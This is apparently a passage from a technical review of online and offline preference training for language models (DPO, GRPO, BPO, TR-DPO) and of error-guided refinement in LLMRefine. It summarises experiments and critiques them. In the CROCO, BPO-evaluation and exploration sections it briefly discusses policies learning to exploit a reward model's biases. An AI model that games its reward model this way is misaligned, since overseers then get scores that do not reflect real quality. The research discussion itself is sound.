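*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared online and offline training based on the same preference labels. An 11-billion-parameter preference model, used in place of human raters, relabelled pairs of responses in four public data sets. The offline policy learned directly from these pairs. For online training, a smaller preference model learned from the same pairs and then judged the policy's new responses, so online training used no additional labels from the larger model. Most policies had 770 million parameters, and both methods used the IPO loss.

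The researchers measured each policy's win rate against a fixed opponent, with the 11-billion-parameter model as judge, and plotted it against the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. Online training generally won more often at the same divergence and reached a higher peak on all four data sets, although the peaks were closer for harmlessness and for conversations from Chat Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. The researchers tried several learning rates, penalties and training lengths for the offline method but only one configuration for the online method, so poor tuning of the offline method probably doesn't explain the gap, and they went on to test five other explanations.

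Online training may do better simply because it exposes the policy to a greater variety of responses. To check, the researchers saved every pair from an online run and trained a new policy on them. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, because the starting model and every update are the same. In random order, the same pairs gave little improvement over ordinary offline training, except on Chat Arena, where results were much closer to those of online training. Light shuffling did no harm, and performance dropped only with heavier shuffling. With most data sets, a pair is most useful if it arrives while the policy still writes similar responses.

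Poor responses in the fixed data do not explain the gap. Tang and colleagues sampled new pairs from the finished online policy, which had a very high win rate, and labelled them with the 11-billion-parameter model. A policy trained offline on these pairs improved only slightly on its starting point. The responses were much better than those in the original data, but very unlike anything the policy would have written itself.

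Another possibility is that the preference model used online is better at telling good responses from bad. A DPO or IPO policy also classifies pairs, by comparing how much training has changed each response's probability. The preference models were more accurate, reaching 70 to 90 per cent on their training data, while offline policies peaked at about 70. But policies that classified pairs more accurately did not produce better responses. Online policies produced the best responses, yet scored around or below 50 per cent on the original pairs. Offline training had taught the policy to rank existing responses, which proved to be a different skill from writing new ones. The probability of the preferred responses fell in all the experiments, most steeply offline.

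To test whether the gap came from contrasting a better response with a worse one, the researchers replaced IPO with plain fine-tuning on the better response. Online training still did better than offline training, except on Chat Arena. But with this loss, training on the shuffled online pairs worked about as well as online training, so the variety of responses may be enough to explain the gap in this case. The gap between online and offline training narrowed only slowly with larger policies of 3 and 11 billion parameters.

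Tang and colleagues got better results from offline data that was close to the starting policy. Pairs with at least one response from the starting model worked better than pairs written entirely by later versions. A larger difference in quality between the two responses did not help by itself. The raters were simulated and the models were small even for 2024, but the shuffling experiment controls for the content of the data unusually well.

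### New responses every few steps

If light shuffling is harmless, the policy may not need new pairs at every step. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this at Meta with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They used one copy of the model to generate responses and trained another, copying the trained weights to the generator every s steps. Training is fully online when s = 1, and the generator is up to nine updates behind when s = 10. In offline training, the starting model generates all the responses.

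For chat, the policy generated several answers to each of 1,000 prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT. Athene-RM-8B, an open reward model, scored the answers, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt formed a preference pair. For mathematics, a program checked each final answer against a known solution, and each pair combined a randomly chosen correct response with an incorrect one. The researchers skipped problems whose responses were all correct or all incorrect.

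The next table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval (judged by GPT-4-1106), scores on the chat benchmark ArenaHard (judged by GPT-4o), and accuracy on three sets of math problems.

| Training | AlpacaEval | ArenaHard | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3 | 27.8 | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 38.2 | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| DPO, s = 100 | – | – | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
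| DPO, s = 10 | 81.6 | 43.0 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| DPO, s = 5 | 78.7 | 49.8 | – | – | – |
| Online DPO, s = 1 | 83.1 | 50.4 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 54.3 | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

This comparison is cleaner than the one in OAIF because the same reward model or checking program labelled the offline and online pairs. The offline pairs also came from the starting model, so there was a gradual shift but no initial one. On AlpacaEval, offline DPO still ended 30 points behind online DPO. Repetition may account for part of that gap. One pass through the chat prompts takes about 32 steps and training lasted 1,500, so the offline policy could have trained on each pair about 47 times, whereas the online policy generated new answers to the same prompts. Lanchantin and colleagues limited the harm from repetition by selecting the best checkpoint on separate prompts. The size of the gain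 also depends on the judge. With GPT-4o judging AlpacaEval, online DPO raised the win rate from 32.0 to 62.8, a much smaller gain than with GPT-4-1106.

Semi-online training with s = 10 came within 1.5 points of online DPO on AlpacaEval, and in mathematics even s = 100 caused no measurable drop in performance. But on ArenaHard, s = 10 was 7.4 points behind online DPO, well outside the margins of error, while s = 5 was level. For chat, the researchers found s = 100 too unstable to use with their settings. Earlier, the *BPO* experiments showed that semi-online DPO can outperform the fully online version.

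Setting s = 10 reduces waiting time. A fully online run of 1,500 steps has to copy the weights 1,500 times, and it can't start generating responses for the next batch until the last update is finished. A run with s = 10 copies the weights 150 times, and it can generate responses for ten steps in parallel while other processors train the model. The policy still generates as many responses as before, and the evaluator still scores them all, so total computation hardly changes. Lanchantin and colleagues say that the speed-up depends on the implementation and grows with s. It should matter most for large models, whose responses take more computation to generate.

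### Online DPO and GRPO

GRPO also learns from fresh responses, but it uses the scores of a whole group instead of one pair. In the Meta experiments, online DPO led by 8 points on AlpacaEval, GRPO led by 4 points on ArenaHard, and the differences in mathematics were within the margins of error. Lanchantin and colleagues also tried a DPO loss averaged over every combination of a correct and an incorrect response, and then added the GRPO loss to it. Neither change made a substantial difference. The freshness of the responses mattered more than the choice among these losses. DPO needs less memory than GRPO because each update processes only two responses per prompt.

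Both losses improve only what the evaluator rewards. Online DPO on chat prompts alone lowered Math500 accuracy from 47.4 to 35.0 per cent. Training on chat and mathematics together raised accuracy to 57.3 per cent, and the AlpacaEval win rate, with GPT-4o as judge, was 65.6 per cent, slightly higher than after chat training alone.

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared a GRPO variant with offline methods, using the same code and Qwen 2.5 model family throughout. The training problems came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics questions, and the offline preference pairs came from the model's own attempts.

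| Training | GSM8K, 0.5B model (%) | GSM8K, 1.5B model (%) | MATH, 1.5B model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 26.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.0 | 54.4 | 27.0 |
| GRPO variant | 32.5 | 58.0 | 26.6 |

Li's explanation is that the larger model solves enough problems to learn from its own successes. The variant samples four responses per problem, and if all four fail, the group provides no training signal. This happens 81 per cent of the time for a model that solves a problem one time in twenty, but only 20 per cent of the time for a model that solves it one time in three.

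The 8.9-point lead over DPO on GSM8K disappeared on the harder MATH problems, and Li attributes much of the difference between algorithms to how reliably the model formats its answer. Online training took about six times as long as supervised fine-tuning at 1.5 billion parameters. Two other GRPO variants also trained on fresh responses, but reached only 39.6 and 5.2 per cent on GSM8K with the 1.5B model. Li did not run online methods at 3 or 7 billion parameters, so the paper's most striking result, that the worst method at small scale became the best at 7 billion, applies only to offline methods.

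### When fixed pairs do as well

In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) found that offline DPO did better than online DPO, the opposite of Guo and colleagues' result. They trained EuroLLM-9B, a model for European languages, on preference pairs built from its own responses. For the offline version, the model wrote 64 responses to each prompt, and a reward model trained on English preferences scored them. The chosen response was the one with the highest score, and the rejected response was the one whose score was closest to two standard deviations below the mean. On a set of Danish language tests, offline DPO gained about 0.6 points by step 200 and kept the gain. Online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the model's score before DPO and fluctuated more.

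Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a feedback loop in which the online policy learns to exploit the reward model's biases. Their experiment doesn't test that explanation, and an external reward model can't be the whole problem, because Lanchantin and colleagues also used one and online training did much better. A simpler possible explanation is that the online policy generated only 16 responses per prompt, to save computation, while the offline policy's data came from 64. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 64 responses averages 2.3 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 16 averages 1.8, so the offline policy had better responses to learn from.

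The tests may also have been poorly suited to showing a difference. They cover skills such as reading comprehension and judging whether a sentence is grammatical, and the untrained model already averaged 65.0. When Zhang and colleagues trained EuroLLM-9B offline, its average score over seven languages rose by 0.2 points with responses from a smaller model and 0.4 with its own. Offline DPO produced clearer gains in open-ended writing, but they did not compare it with online DPO on that task. They call the online result suggestive, and it covers one language and one training method that adjusts only a small set of added weights.

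They also cite a theorem by Pan and colleagues, according to which online DPO reduces to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses. The theorem assumes that the chosen responses are fixed in advance, for instance because people or a stronger model wrote them, and that the current policy writes only the rejected ones. It also assumes a small β. The DPO weight σ(−β · margin) is then close to ½ for every pair, and the average update points in the direction

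(β/2) · [ average of ∇log π(y⁺) − average of ∇log π(y⁻) ]

When the policy generates y⁻, the second average is zero because the probabilities of all responses always sum to one. This leaves the first average, which is the update for fine-tuning on the chosen responses. A more exact calculation adds a weak penalty for moving away from the reference model. The approximation is accurate only when β · margin is small, so it gets worse as the margin grows, even if β is small.

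Pan and colleagues tested the prediction on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that started with an AlpacaEval win rate of 12.7 per cent. With chosen responses from the UltraFeedback prompts, online DPO raised this to 37.6 and fine-tuning raised it to 35.8. With a smaller data set, online DPO reached 19.0 and fine-tuning 18.7. In offline experiments, they also found that the quality of the chosen response mattered more than that of the rejected one. Replacing a low-quality chosen response with the best available raised the win rate from 25.8 to 36.5, whereas the win rate stayed between 33.6 and 36.5 when they varied the quality of the rejected response.

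In OAIF and in the online run of Zhang and colleagues, the policy writes both responses, so the theorem does not apply, but a similar calculation does. Over many pairs, the average of ∇log π for the winners and the average for the losers must cancel, because together they cover all the policy's samples. While the weights are near ½, as they always are at the start of training, the update is therefore again equivalent to fine-tuning on the winners. These winners are the policy's own better responses and improve as it does, whereas a fixed set of chosen responses limits what the policy can learn from fine-tuning. The calculation also suggests why online DPO and GRPO perform alike. In a group of two with scores of 1 and 0, GRPO's advantages are +1 and −1, which push the policy in essentially the same direction as DPO.

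Fresh responses should help most when training is long enough for the policy to move away from its starting point and the evaluator can still judge the policy's responses. Both conditions held in the Meta chat experiments and in OAIF with the large judge. Fixed pairs are competitive when the starting model wrote them and training is short, as in *CROCO*. They are also competitive when the online judge is much less accurate than the people who labelled the fixed set, as with PaLM 2-XS on TL;DR. Fixed pairs can be the better choice if their chosen responses are better than the policy could write. Pan and colleagues combined the two sources by replacing 10 per cent of the rejected responses with the policy's own. The AlpacaEval win rate rose from 34.5 to 39.4 with good chosen responses, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 with poor ones.

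### Exploration

Online training can reward only responses that the policy generates. If one response in a thousand uses a better approach, a sampled pair will contain such a response about 0.2 per cent of the time, and a group of 64 will contain one about 6 per cent of the time. Sampling more responses therefore helps, but it takes more compute. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more probable, also increases variety. Guo and colleagues used a temperature of 0.9, and Lanchantin and colleagues used 1.0.

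Training tends to reduce this variety. In the Meta mathematics experiments, the entropy of the policy's next-token probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread, fell substantially under both online DPO and GRPO. A low-entropy policy produces nearly the same response each time, so comparing them provides less training signal. The researchers added a term to the DPO loss that rewarded higher entropy, but found it hard to keep entropy stable throughout training.

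Exploration bonuses encourage unfamiliar responses more directly. Exploratory preference optimisation (XPO), for example, adds a term to the online DPO loss that lowers the probability of responses typical of the reference model, leaving more probability for others. But a learned evaluator is least reliable on unfamiliar responses, so a bonus may lead the policy to the evaluator's mistakes as easily as to better answers.

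## Which version should the model be kept close to, and how often is new feedback needed?

In Guo and colleagues' version of online DPO, the reference model stays fixed while the training pairs are always new. Late in a run, the loss therefore compares the policy with a model that is hundreds of updates old. In the *BPO* paper, Xu and colleagues argue that the reference should instead be the behaviour model, the version of the policy that generated the pair.

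### How a fixed reference falls behind

The DPO weight of a pair, σ(−β · margin), depends on how far the policy has moved from the reference. If the starting model wrote the pair, the margin begins at zero and grows as the policy learns from it. For a new pair written late in an online run, the margin can already be far from zero. Suppose the policy has learned to prefer short summaries. It now writes a short summary and a long one, and the log-probability of the short one has risen 30 nats more, relative to the reference, than that of the long one. If the judge prefers the short summary, the margin is 30 and, with β = 0.1, the weight is 0.05, so the policy learns almost nothing from the pair even though it has never trained on it. If the judge prefers the long one, the margin is −30 and the weight is 0.95.

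Under the standard objective, the penalty on drift should stop the policy from changing once it has multiplied the reference probabilities by exp(r/β) and rescaled them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes how, in practice, the penalty grows as the policy improves until it dominates the loss and blocks further progress.

Moving the reference changes where training ends. If the policy reaches its optimum in each round and then becomes the new reference, each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β). After n rounds the factor is exp(nr/β), the same as if the developer had kept the original reference and divided β by n. A moving reference therefore limits how far the policy drifts in each round but not in total, so it is safe only if the evaluator stays accurate as the policy moves far from the starting model.

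### BPO step by step

A BPO run has T training steps and F rounds of annotation, with K = T/F steps between rounds. Every K steps, the procedure is as follows:

1. Copy the current policy into the behaviour model.
2. Draw new prompts and sample two responses to each from the behaviour model.
3. Ask a person or an automatic evaluator which response is better.
4. Train on these pairs for K steps, using each pair once, with the behaviour model as the reference in the DPO, IPO or SLiC loss.

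With F = 1, this is offline training on the starting model's own responses. With F = T, it is on-policy training that differs from ordinary on-policy DPO only in the reference in the last step.

Xu and colleagues trained the small model Gemma-2B on TL;DR and on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with 10,000 prompts for each task. They used an open reward model, RM-deberta, in place of human annotators. They also used it to evaluate the results, counting a win whenever the policy's response scored higher than a human-written text. All methods used β = 0.1 and the same number of labelled pairs. The table gives win rates in per cent, averaged over three random seeds.

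| Training | TL;DR | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 38.8 | 66.2 | 51.2 |
| Offline DPO | 72.0 | 82.2 | 77.5 |
| On-policy DPO | 77.2 | 90.6 | 96.9 |
| On-policy BPO with DPO loss | 89.5 | 93.5 | 97.7 |
| Offline IPO | 68.5 | 81.6 | 90.1 |
| On-policy IPO | 83.7 | 94.5 | 94.5 |
| On-policy BPO with IPO loss | 88.6 | 96.3 | 96.3 |
| Offline SLiC | 74.0 | 83.6 | 90.1 |
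| On-policy SLiC | 82.6 | 90.3 | 95.0 |
| On-policy BPO with SLiC loss | 90.1 | 92.5 | 96.5 |

On TL;DR with the DPO loss, changing the reference added 12.3 points, more than twice what on-policy data had added to offline DPO. On helpfulness and harmlessness it added only 0.8 to 2.9 points, but there the policies already beat the human text more than 90 per cent of the time. Direct comparisons leave more room for a difference, and in these BPO beat on-policy DPO 70.4 per cent of the time on TL;DR, 57.4 on helpfulness and 79.9 on harmlessness, although the last two figures varied considerably between seeds. In the table, the offline IPO and offline SLiC results for harmlessness are identical for all three seeds, which looks like a copying error.

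The behaviour model is usually better than the starting model, so BPO's gain might come simply from having a better reference. To check, Xu and colleagues trained a policy with BPO until it reached win rates of 91.5 per cent on TL;DR and 93.8 per cent on helpfulness, then used that policy as the fixed reference for a new run of on-policy DPO. This run still did clearly worse than BPO, so a better reference alone does not explain the gain.

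The ablation doesn't show whether BPO does better because it keeps the policy near the behaviour model or because it removes the restraint of a fixed reference. When K = 1, the reference and the policy are the same model at each update, so every margin is zero, every DPO weight is ½, and the KL penalty exerts no pull. Only the size of the update limits how far the policy moves. The three losses also push the policy in the same direction, towards the preferred response and away from the other. They differ only in scale, which common optimisers largely cancel. This fits the TL;DR results, where the three BPO variants finished within 1.5 points of each other, while the three on-policy methods with a fixed reference were up to 6.5 points apart. The argument is exact for a single set of weights, but the experiments combined several, as described below. A fixed reference with a much smaller β might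 have closed some of the gap with BPO, but the experiments used β = 0.1 throughout.

### One extra round of annotation

Human annotators can't label a new batch after every training step, so Xu and colleagues varied F, the number of labelling rounds, while keeping the total number of labelled pairs the same. With F = 2 on TL;DR, annotators would label about 5,000 pairs from the starting model, wait for 300 training steps, and then label about 5,000 more from the half-trained policy.

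That single extra round raised the win rate from 72.0 to 80.2 per cent on TL;DR and from 82.2 to 89.1 per cent on helpfulness. This was just under half of the gain from offline DPO to fully on-policy BPO on TL;DR, and about three-fifths of it on helpfulness. On TL;DR, two rounds with a moving reference beat on-policy DPO, which collects new labels at every step. More frequent annotation generally helped further.

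The extra round makes the second half of the data fresher and also updates the reference. A run with two rounds and a fixed reference would have separated the two effects. The distinction matters little for planning a labelling budget, since updating the reference requires no annotation. It matters more for the claim that the reference is what makes infrequent annotation work.

Another way to save human labour is to collect human labels once, train a preference model on them, and use it to label every later round. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) describes iterative DPO of this kind and finds that it consistently beats offline DPO. Human labelling then no longer limits the number of rounds, but generating and scoring new responses still takes a lot of computation.

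### Keeping a moving reference stable

BPO with frequent updates was unstable at first. The researchers trained Gemma with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the model's weights and trains a small set of added matrices called an adapter. With one adapter, on-policy BPO deteriorated early in training. They fixed this by training five adapters and averaging them into one for generating text, so the finished model runs as fast as it would with one. They also gave the baselines five adapters, which keeps the comparison fair.

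They also tried using an exponential moving average of the policy as the reference, which moves a small fraction of the way towards the current policy after each step. With a single adapter and fractions from 0.0001 to 0.05, performance still fell within the first 40 steps. With even smaller fractions, training looked like ordinary on-policy DPO. But at 0.0001 the reference covers only about 0.4 per cent of the distance to the policy in 40 steps, so it is practically fixed. If that run failed as early as the others, the moving reference can't be the only cause. Training a single adapter may have been unstable in itself, and extra adapters improved ordinary online DPO too.

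Moving averages have worked elsewhere. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) used one as the reference model in GRPO. A 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model rose from 50.8 to 53.9 per cent on the competition problems in OlympiadBench, and a 3-billion-parameter model that answers questions with a search engine rose from 29.7 to 45.8 per cent on HotpotQA. The paper also changed how it estimated the KL divergence, so these gains are the combined effect of both changes.

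They also derive a condition for stability. The penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference, and if the pull is too strong for the step size, the policy overshoots. Under simplifying assumptions, the gap between the two stays bounded if

learning rate · β · λ < 1 + η

where η is the share of the old reference that each update keeps, and λ measures how strongly the model's probabilities respond to a change of weights in the most sensitive direction. A slow average, with η near 1, tolerates nearly twice the product that a reference copied at every step does. The condition concerns only the gap, however. The policy and its reference can stay close together while both drift towards worse text.

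### The same model labelled and judged

The main weakness of the BPO experiments is that they used RM-deberta both to choose the winners during training and to score the final responses. A policy that learned to exploit its biases would have scored well without writing better text. The risk is greatest for BPO itself, because a moving reference lets the policy go further towards whatever RM-deberta scores highly. RM-deberta was trained on human preferences for all three kinds of task, so its scores are some evidence of quality, but the paper includes no human ratings or second evaluator.

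The one worked example in the BPO paper doesn't clearly show which method is better. Asked what urgent care is for, the BPO model gave five numbered answers that all begin with "Urgent care is used for". The on-policy DPO model gave ten shorter, more specific answers, such as treating ear infections and sprains. Xu and colleagues prefer the BPO response because it mentions both minor illness and immediate attention, but a reader could reasonably prefer the DPO response.

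In the Meta experiments, a program checked the mathematical answers, which removes most of this worry. Lanchantin and colleagues updated the reference whenever they updated the copy of the model that generated responses. When they kept the reference fixed in online DPO, responses became extremely short and validation scores fell. The model's shorter answers were more often correct at the start of training, and unstable training exaggerated this tendency. Faster training also raised the risk of collapse, so the fixed reference was not the only cause. Runs with a moving reference did not need a set of merged adapters, even when the reference changed at every step.

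For chat, the same researchers kept the reference fixed and still obtained large gains from online DPO, using β = 0.01 compared with 0.1 for mathematics. Their GRPO runs also used a fixed reference, with β = 0.001, and matched online DPO in mathematics. The choice of reference plausibly matters mainly when the penalty is strong enough to constrain the policy noticeably.

Fu and Xue (2026) provide a partial test on chat in *TPMM-DPO*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for three rounds. In the second and third, the previous round's policy both generated the responses and served as the reference, as in BPO. A reward model labelled the pairs, and a separate judge, GPT-4.1-nano, compared the results with the starting model. They also randomly swapped some of the labels to imitate annotation errors. The last column shows their own method, which uses a weighted average of all earlier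 versions as the reference.

| Labels swapped | Win rate after round 1 (%) | Round 2 (%) | Round 3 (%) | Round 3, averaged reference (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 | 70.8 |
| 10 per cent | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 | 68.4 |
| 30 per cent | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.2 | 58.9 |
| 50 per cent | 50.6 | 50.1 | 49.0 | 50.1 |

A second round helped unless the labels were random, so the benefit of one more round doesn't depend on having the labelling model judge. A third round helped only with clean labels. Fu and Xue argue that when a policy that has learned from wrong labels becomes the reference, the next round builds on its mistakes. They did not run the three rounds with the starting model as a fixed reference, so noisy labels alone might account for the decline. Their averaged reference did better even without swapped labels, which suggests the latest policy is not always the best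 reference.

### TR-DPO and offline training

Updating the reference model during training can help even if the data never change. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024) proposed TR-DPO (trust region DPO), which uses either soft or hard updates. A soft update blends the policy's weights into the reference after every step, and a hard update replaces the reference with the policy every τ steps. Because the pairs are fixed, the reference is never the model that generated the current data, which is the main difference from BPO.

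Their explanation is that DPO often lowers the probability of both responses in a pair. Once the margin is large, the pair's weight is close to zero, so further training can hardly reverse the decline. Resetting the reference returns the margin to zero and the weight to ½. In a toy problem small enough to track every possible response, DPO moved probability to responses outside the data, while TR-DPO reduced the probability of those responses.

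They then trained two 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models, the base model on UltraFeedback pairs and the instruct model on pairs of its own responses. GPT-4 was the judge.

| Training | Base: AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | Base: Arena-Hard | Instruct: AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | Instruct: AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected | Instruct: Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.2 | 15.9 | 40.3 | 37.9 | 32.6 |
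| TR-DPO, soft | 27.3 | 21.3 | 43.5 | 46.8 | 34.7 |
| TR-DPO, hard | 27.7 | 20.2 | 42.8 | 47.2 | 32.4 |

The gain was much smaller for the model that had written its own pairs. Its uncorrected win rate rose by about 9 points but its length-corrected rate rose by only about 3, so longer responses probably account for much of the improvement. Results on TL;DR with Pythia, an older family of open models, were mixed. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, hard updates won 49.4 per cent of comparisons with DPO and lost 41.0 per cent. In the 12-billion-parameter model, both forms of TR-DPO lost slightly more often than they won.

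In these offline experiments, updating the reference also raised quality further than weakening the penalty by lowering β. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with several values of β and plotted GPT-4's quality ratings against the KL divergence from the starting model. DPO and TR-DPO did equally well at small divergences, but DPO's quality declined earlier as divergence grew, and none of the β values tested let it match TR-DPO's peak.

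### Resetting or dropping the reference

The same problem occurs in long reinforcement-learning runs. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that the KL term came to dominate the loss and updates shrank. Periodically replacing the reference with a recent copy of the policy and restarting the optimiser allowed training to continue. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) trains models that take both text and images on preference pairs in stages, from easy to difficult, and resets the reference after each stage.

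*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) tested reference resets with a learned reward model on TL;DR. Resets improved performance and led the policy to regions where the reward model was more accurate. This is encouraging for BPO because it suggests that a policy with a moving reference need not exploit the evaluator.

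Some developers drop the reference model, which takes up memory and requires an extra pass for every response. Ackermann and colleagues note that the recent GLM-4.5 and Olmo projects abandoned the KL penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards, but warn that this is riskier with a reward model or an LLM judge. For preference pairs, contrastive preference optimisation (CPO) replaces the DPO loss with one that needs no reference model. But *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) cites work by Liu and colleagues in which models degenerated without the penalty because they assigned extreme probabilities to some responses.

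In contrast to the BPO ablation, the same work found that a better fixed reference helped. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) reports that weakening the penalty raised the AlpacaEval 2 score of an offline-trained Mistral 7B model from 12.36 to 16.25, and a stronger reference raised it to 20.25. A reference from the Llama 3 family helped less, which suggests that a strong reference must also be compatible with the policy. But Liu and colleagues trained on fixed pairs, whereas the policy in the BPO ablation kept generating new ones.

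## How is a single output corrected step by step from marked errors?

Refinement leaves the model's weights alone, so it needs no reference model and no penalty for drift. It does need a rule for deciding when a revision should replace the text before it, because a language model that tries to correct one error may miss it or add another. In *LLMRefine*, Xu and colleagues treated the problem as a search for the text with the fewest and mildest marked errors. For each source text, the procedure is as follows:

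1. Generate a first output.
2. Run the error detector on the current text, and stop if it finds no errors.
3. Prompt the language model with the source, the current text and the marked errors, and sample a revision.
4. Run the detector on the revision and convert its marks into a score.
5. Accept the revision as the current text, or reject it and keep the old text.
6. Return to step 2, for at most ten rounds.

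If a revision is accepted, the next prompt contains the new text and the errors marked in it. If the revision is rejected, the model receives the same prompt again, so only random sampling can produce a different revision. The prompt contains no instruction to leave the unmarked text unchanged.

### When to accept a revision

Xu and colleagues compared three rules for step 5. "Always accept" keeps every revision, whatever its score. "Greedy uphill" keeps a revision only if it scores higher than the current text. Simulated annealing, an older search method, keeps every revision that is at least as good and sometimes keeps a worse one, in case it leads somewhere better. The probability of acceptance is

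min( 1, exp( (score of revision − score of current text) / (n · T) ) )

The temperature T starts at 0.8 and falls by 10 per cent after each round, and n is a constant. As before, a minor error deducts 1 point and a major error deducts 5.

The paper describes n in two ways. It is the maximum number of rounds, which was 10, in the text below the formula, but the experimental details describe it as a constant that the researchers tuned on earlier translation data and set to 4. The second description is more specific and probably matches what they ran. The next table gives the probability of accepting a worse revision under each reading.

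| Revision | n = 4, round 1 | n = 4, round 10 | n = 10, round 1 | n = 10, round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One point worse | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Five points worse | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.20 |

With n = 4, the search accepts new minor errors throughout but almost never accepts a new major error by the end. With n = 10, it would still accept one in five new major errors at that point. The same formula is much more permissive for summaries, which the detector scores from 1 to 5. Even with n = 4, a summary with a critical error would replace one with a minor error 39 per cent of the time in the first round.

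The waiting-meal sentence shows the difference between the rules. The original translation and the first four revisions each had one major error, so they all scored −5. Greedy uphill rejects ties, so it kept the original translation for all five rounds. Simulated annealing always accepts ties, so it could move through several bad translations until it reached a good one. It never had to accept a lower score in this example, so a simpler rule that accepts ties would have followed the same path.

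Xu and colleagues ran all three rules on outputs in which the detector had found errors. They scored translations with MetricX, which compared each one with a human reference. They scored answers and summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a text shares with a reference text in the same order. Higher scores are better on both metrics. The table shows the results after five rounds.

| Rule | Chinese-English 2022 | Chinese-English 2023 | English-German 2022 | English-German 2023 | Answers | Summaries |
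|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First output | 67.6 | 67.3 | 79.0 | 77.0 | 18.3 | 26.1 |
| Always accept | 69.9 | 68.3 | 80.0 | 78.1 | 25.4 | 27.4 |
| Greedy uphill | 69.6 | 68.9 | 80.1 | 77.3 | 25.7 | 27.4 |
| Simulated annealing | 70.1 | 69.2 | 81.0 | 78.4 | 26.4 | 28.3 |

Simulated annealing did best in every column, although its lead in translation was at most 1.1 points. After one round, the three rules had been within 0.4 points of one another in translation. Professional annotators also compared the English-German translations after five rounds. They preferred simulated annealing in 38 per cent of cases and always accepting in 24 per cent. When the alternative was greedy uphill, they preferred simulated annealing in 31 per cent of cases and greedy uphill in 22 per cent.

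The acceptance rule may not account for all of simulated annealing's advantage. In simulated annealing, T also controls how randomly the model samples its revisions, so revisions become more conservative as T falls. The other two rules sampled at a temperature of 0.8 throughout. A run that combined greedy acceptance with a falling sampling temperature would have separated the two effects. The published algorithm returns the last accepted text. Returning the best text found would be an easy improvement, but it was not tried.

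### What detailed feedback adds

Xu and colleagues measured the value of marked errors by limiting refinement to one round and varying what they told PaLM 2. The simplest prompt was only a request to improve the text. The others added a statement that the text contained errors, a score derived from the detector's marks, or the marks themselves. In the table, "flagged" translations are those in which the detector found errors.

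| Feedback | Chinese-English, all | Chinese-English, flagged | English-German, all | English-German, flagged | Answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First output | 75.3 | 66.1 | 83.1 | 77.0 | 17.6 | 28.7 |
| "Improve" only | 75.6 | 67.7 | 78.9 | 77.1 | 19.2 | 28.8 |
| Contains errors | 75.7 | 67.6 | 83.3 | 77.9 | 21.6 | 29.1 |
| Score | 75.6 | 67.5 | 83.2 | 77.2 | 21.9 | 29.4 |
| Marked errors | 75.9 | 68.8 | 83.5 | 78.6 | 26.1 | 30.5 |

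The translation columns use the WMT 2022 test sets. The gains on the full sets are small because the detector flagged only 22 per cent of the Chinese-English translations and 23 per cent of the English-German ones, and the rest stayed unchanged. On flagged Chinese-English translations, revising with marked errors raised the score by 2.7 points over the first output, compared with 1.6 points for a plain request to improve.

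In English-German, the same request lowered the average score over all translations by 4.2 points but left the flagged ones almost unchanged. The loss must therefore have come from the other translations, which fell by about 5.5 points on average as PaLM 2 rewrote German text that was already good. Asking it to edit only the flagged translations, and telling it only that they contained errors, avoided this loss and scored within 0.2 points of the full feedback. On that test set, the detector was most useful for identifying which translations not to edit.

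The answers to questions improved most, from 17.6 to 26.1 ROUGE-L. The detector flagged 937 of the 948 answers, so choosing which to edit contributed little to the gain. Its feedback supplied missing content as well as locating faults. For the answer about *Drag Me to Hell*, it quoted a sentence about the film's awards from the source passage that the answer had left out. Copying such sentences into an answer increases its word overlap with the reference, which raises ROUGE-L. The gain therefore reflects both better editing and help in selecting the content.

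An ablation on flagged translations from other WMT 2022 systems tested the parts of the feedback separately. For Chinese-English, giving the location of the errors improved MetricX by 0.7 points over saying only that the sentence contained errors. Giving their type or severity also helped, and giving all three worked best. Full feedback also raised the share of errors corrected by 17 per cent for Chinese-English and 13 per cent for English-German. However, an error counted as corrected when the detector no longer marked it, so these two figures do not establish that the errors were really corrected.

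Annotators then compared the refined translations with the alternatives on the 465 flagged English-German examples. One rater judged each pair.

| Marked errors against | Wins (%) | Ties (%) | Losses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First output | 38 | 46 | 16 |
| "Improve" only | 39 | 45 | 16 |
| Contains errors | 34 | 48 | 18 |
| Score | 33 | 40 | 27 |

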